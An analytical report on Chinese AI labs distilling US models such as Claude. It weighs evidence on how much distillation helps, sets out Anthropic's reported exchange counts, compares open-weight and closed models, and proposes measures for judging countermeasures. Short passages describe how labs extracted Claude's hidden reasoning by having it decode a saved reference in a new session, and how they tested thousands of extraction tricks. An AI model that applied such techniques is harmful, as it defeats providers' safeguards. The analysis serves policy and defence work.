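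DeepSeek's work on R1 offers evidence for both sides. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. If DeepSeek's account is right, a lab with a strong pretrained model can develop a great deal of reasoning ability without a teacher model.

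DeepSeek wrote that its own models produced R1's roughly 600,000 reasoning examples and that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Outsiders cannot check this account, and the NSA, CISA and FBI contradict it by alleging that DeepSeek distilled US models to train R1.

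The same project showed how well distillation can work. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1's development to train much smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these distilled models did better than small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) noted that two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini at programming and mathematics. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes attempts by several other teams to reproduce the effect, mostly using mathematics and coding problems and R1's checked reasoning.

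These students were far smaller than their teacher and learned from its full reasoning. Moonshot and Alibaba train large models that are already capable, so each example probably teaches them less. Anthropic also hides Claude's full reasoning, but Moonshot and DeepSeek got around that by saving the coded reference Claude returned in its place, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into text.

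IAPS cautioned that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training and do not always improve the student. It added that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, which has become an important way to make models more capable. Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for small models, because students that first learned from a teacher then gained a lot from reinforcement learning. The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) is sceptical about distillation's overall importance but also describes a stronger model's outputs as an efficient way to start reasoning training.

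Anthropic reported in September, based on its own research, that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It now says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. In February it had said only that this was likely. These findings matter more than any count of accounts, but Anthropic published no scores, student model sizes or methods, so readers cannot tell whether "significant" means a gain of two points on a coding test or twenty.

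### Core or supplement

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of the six accused companies' development strategy and wrote that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They did not estimate how much time or money it saves.

Toner had given senators a more cautious assessment on 22 April, the day before the memo. She thought distillation clearly helped Chinese developers but was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they trailed US companies so closely. In her view, several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, mattered at least as much. She stressed that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

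Toner divided what a competitor might steal into finished models and the algorithms, data and hardware needed to make them. Distillation mainly supplies data, which lets a lab speed up or skip some phases of training. It does not supply the many small insights about how to train a model, which competitors can acquire by hiring people or spying. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.

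*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* goes further than Toner and argues that stopping distillation would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, which would be worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Yet the largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from Alibaba, one of those big companies. Alibaba may have needed Claude's answers more than Interconnected's prediction implies, or it may have used them because they were cheap.

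Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also gives a reason to take copying more seriously. It argues that many of the most notable innovations in language models have come from the labs with the most computing power, and sees no reason to expect labs with less to innovate much faster. If so, Chinese labs probably keep up partly by replicating American advances. But replication includes reading published papers and hiring experienced researchers, so this does not show that distillation is the main way they keep up.

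The source of a model's abilities is also becoming harder to trace. Lambert pointed out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. A strong student model is therefore weaker evidence than before that its maker relied on fake accounts.

The public evidence fits Toner's assessment better than the agencies'. The volumes are large enough to matter in post-training, and labs probably would not make this much effort without some benefit. But DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero, and the chips and engineering that any large model requires, make it hard to believe that everything besides distillation is secondary. Toner testified before Anthropic reported the much larger volumes of the summer, which somewhat strengthen the case that distillation matters, though volume alone is weak evidence of benefit.

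Both sides could also mean different things by importance. If a lab needed distilled examples to complete one short stage, distillation would be essential despite its small share of the work. It would be useful to know how much later or weaker a model such as Kimi K3 would have been without those examples, but no one has published an answer.

### What companies reported after April

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported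 that Anthropic also told White House officials. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The campaign in the letter ran from 22 April to 5 June, starting the day before Kratsios signed the memo and continuing for six weeks afterwards. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in a Fortune article about Anthropic's appeal for government help that there was no ready remedy because export controls did not cover distillation at scale.

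In September Anthropic reported much higher numbers. The table compares them with those in its February report, which did not give each campaign's duration.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
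| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Alibaba may have sped up after the June letter. If that letter counted every exchange in the period it covered, at least 122 million took place between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with the letter's average of 640,000 a day. But Anthropic may instead have discovered later that Alibaba was behind more of the May traffic than the letter counted. Anthropic did not say which explanation was right.

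The totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek include customer requests that the two labs secretly forwarded to Claude. The labs may have forwarded some of these mainly to give customers better answers, so a lab's total is not a count of the examples it trained on.

Despite these uncertainties, the reports show that public accusations and the memo did not stop the labs. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which Anthropic had named in February, were using Claude heavily in the summer. MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Because the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted to harvest the users' exchanges.

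Anthropic had not seen any attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access seems to have protected those models, but it also keeps honest customers from using them, and Anthropic did not need the memo to restrict access.

### The gap between open-weight and US models

If the measures were working, Chinese models might fall further behind American ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so analysts often compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which are mainly American.

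Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Lambert gave a much wider range in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, and Uren quoted DeepSeek's estimate of its own V4 model's lag. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published the most recent comparison in October in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

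| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects | The same, over the whole history of open models | 6–18 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by Uren | V4 and the best models | 3–6 months |
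| SCSP | Kimi K3 (158) and Claude Fable 5 (163) | 5 index points |

Epoch AI says eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the gap was seven points, or three months. Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that they look best on tests their developers can see and prepare for. That fits Kratsios's remark that distilled models seem comparable only "on select benchmarks", but a lab can also prepare for a public test without distillation.

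The index contains no evidence that the measures have held Chinese models back. The gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 is smaller than the average gap for the first half of the year, although a single pair of models is weak evidence of a trend. This comparison may also understate the American lead, since Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from the public.

The earlier history suggests that distillation does not explain every change in the gap between the best US and Chinese models. SCSP's chart shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say that several Chinese labs were distilling American models during 2025. Distillation evidently did not let them keep pace that year, though they might have fallen further behind without it. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot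 distinguish abilities that Chinese labs developed themselves from those they copied.

### Why these trends do not isolate the measures' effect

A company that gets better at detecting distillation can report more of it even when the actual amount falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs send 90 million exchanges in one quarter and the company detects and reports a third of them, or 30 million. If the labs send 60 million in the next quarter and the company detects three quarters of them, it reports 45 million. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers during 2026, so its counts could have risen partly because of better detection.

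A fall in reported cases would be just as ambiguous, because a lab may have found a route the company cannot see. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered direct campaigns easier to stop than the purchase of other people's conversations with US models. When a lab buys transcripts from a data vendor, the original requests came from ordinary users, so nothing in them points to the lab.

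Model quality also responds slowly to the measures. A lab can keep training on answers it collected before the April memo for as long as they remain useful, so a model it releases in the autumn may still rely on them. A disappointing new model wouldn't prove that the measures worked, since the lab may have run short of chips rather than distilled data.

The government's measures also came late. The agencies did not issue their advisory until 8 September. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted up to August, so its figures can show that the memo and the diplomatic protests failed to deter the labs, but not whether the advisory helped.

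OpenAI published a more recent post in November, which reported a sharp fall in the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning, according to the headline of DoNews's summary. This is encouraging evidence for OpenAI's own defences, but it does not show that the government contributed. The success rate can also be misleading on its own. Anthropic described a lab that tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. In a test of that size, a 99 percent failure rate would still leave about 120 tricks that work.

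### Figures that would show an effect

Better evidence exists, but different organisations hold it.

| Figure | What would suggest the measures work | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a campaign's first request to its blocking, and exchanges completed by then | Both fall | Model providers |
| Repeat attempts after a ban | Labs take longer to return, or return with less traffic | Model providers, more fully if they compare records |
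| Cost per usable training example | It rises sharply | The distilling labs, with account suppliers knowing part of it |
| A model's scores with and without distilled data | The contribution shrinks | The distilling labs, and perhaps US intelligence agencies |

Cost per usable example is especially helpful because it combines the effects of several defences. Suppose a lab sends a million requests at 10 cents each through 1,000 accounts that cost $30 apiece, and can use 80 percent of the answers. It pays $130,000 for 800,000 examples, or about 16 cents each. If faster bans force it to buy 10,000 accounts for the same million requests, and altered answers reduce the usable share to 40 percent, it pays $400,000 for 400,000 examples, or $1 each.

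The sixfold increase in these invented numbers would be a real success for the defenders, but it might not stop distillation. A dataset the size of R1's would still cost only about $800,000. That is a serious expense next to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, but a well-funded lab could probably afford it.

Model providers could correct for changes in detection by running test campaigns against themselves. Each month, a separate team at Anthropic could open false accounts and imitate a distiller without telling the staff who look for distillers. If the staff caught half the test traffic in April and 80 percent in October, Anthropic would have a rough basis for adjusting its counts. The team would have to copy real distillers' newest methods, or the tests would become too easy.

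Providers could separate the government's contribution from their own by recording which bans began with a federal warning and how much sooner those campaigns ended than similar ones without a warning. They could publish quarterly totals without naming the signal that exposed each campaign. Distillers would learn how long Anthropic, for example, usually takes to block a campaign, but they can already measure how long their own accounts last.
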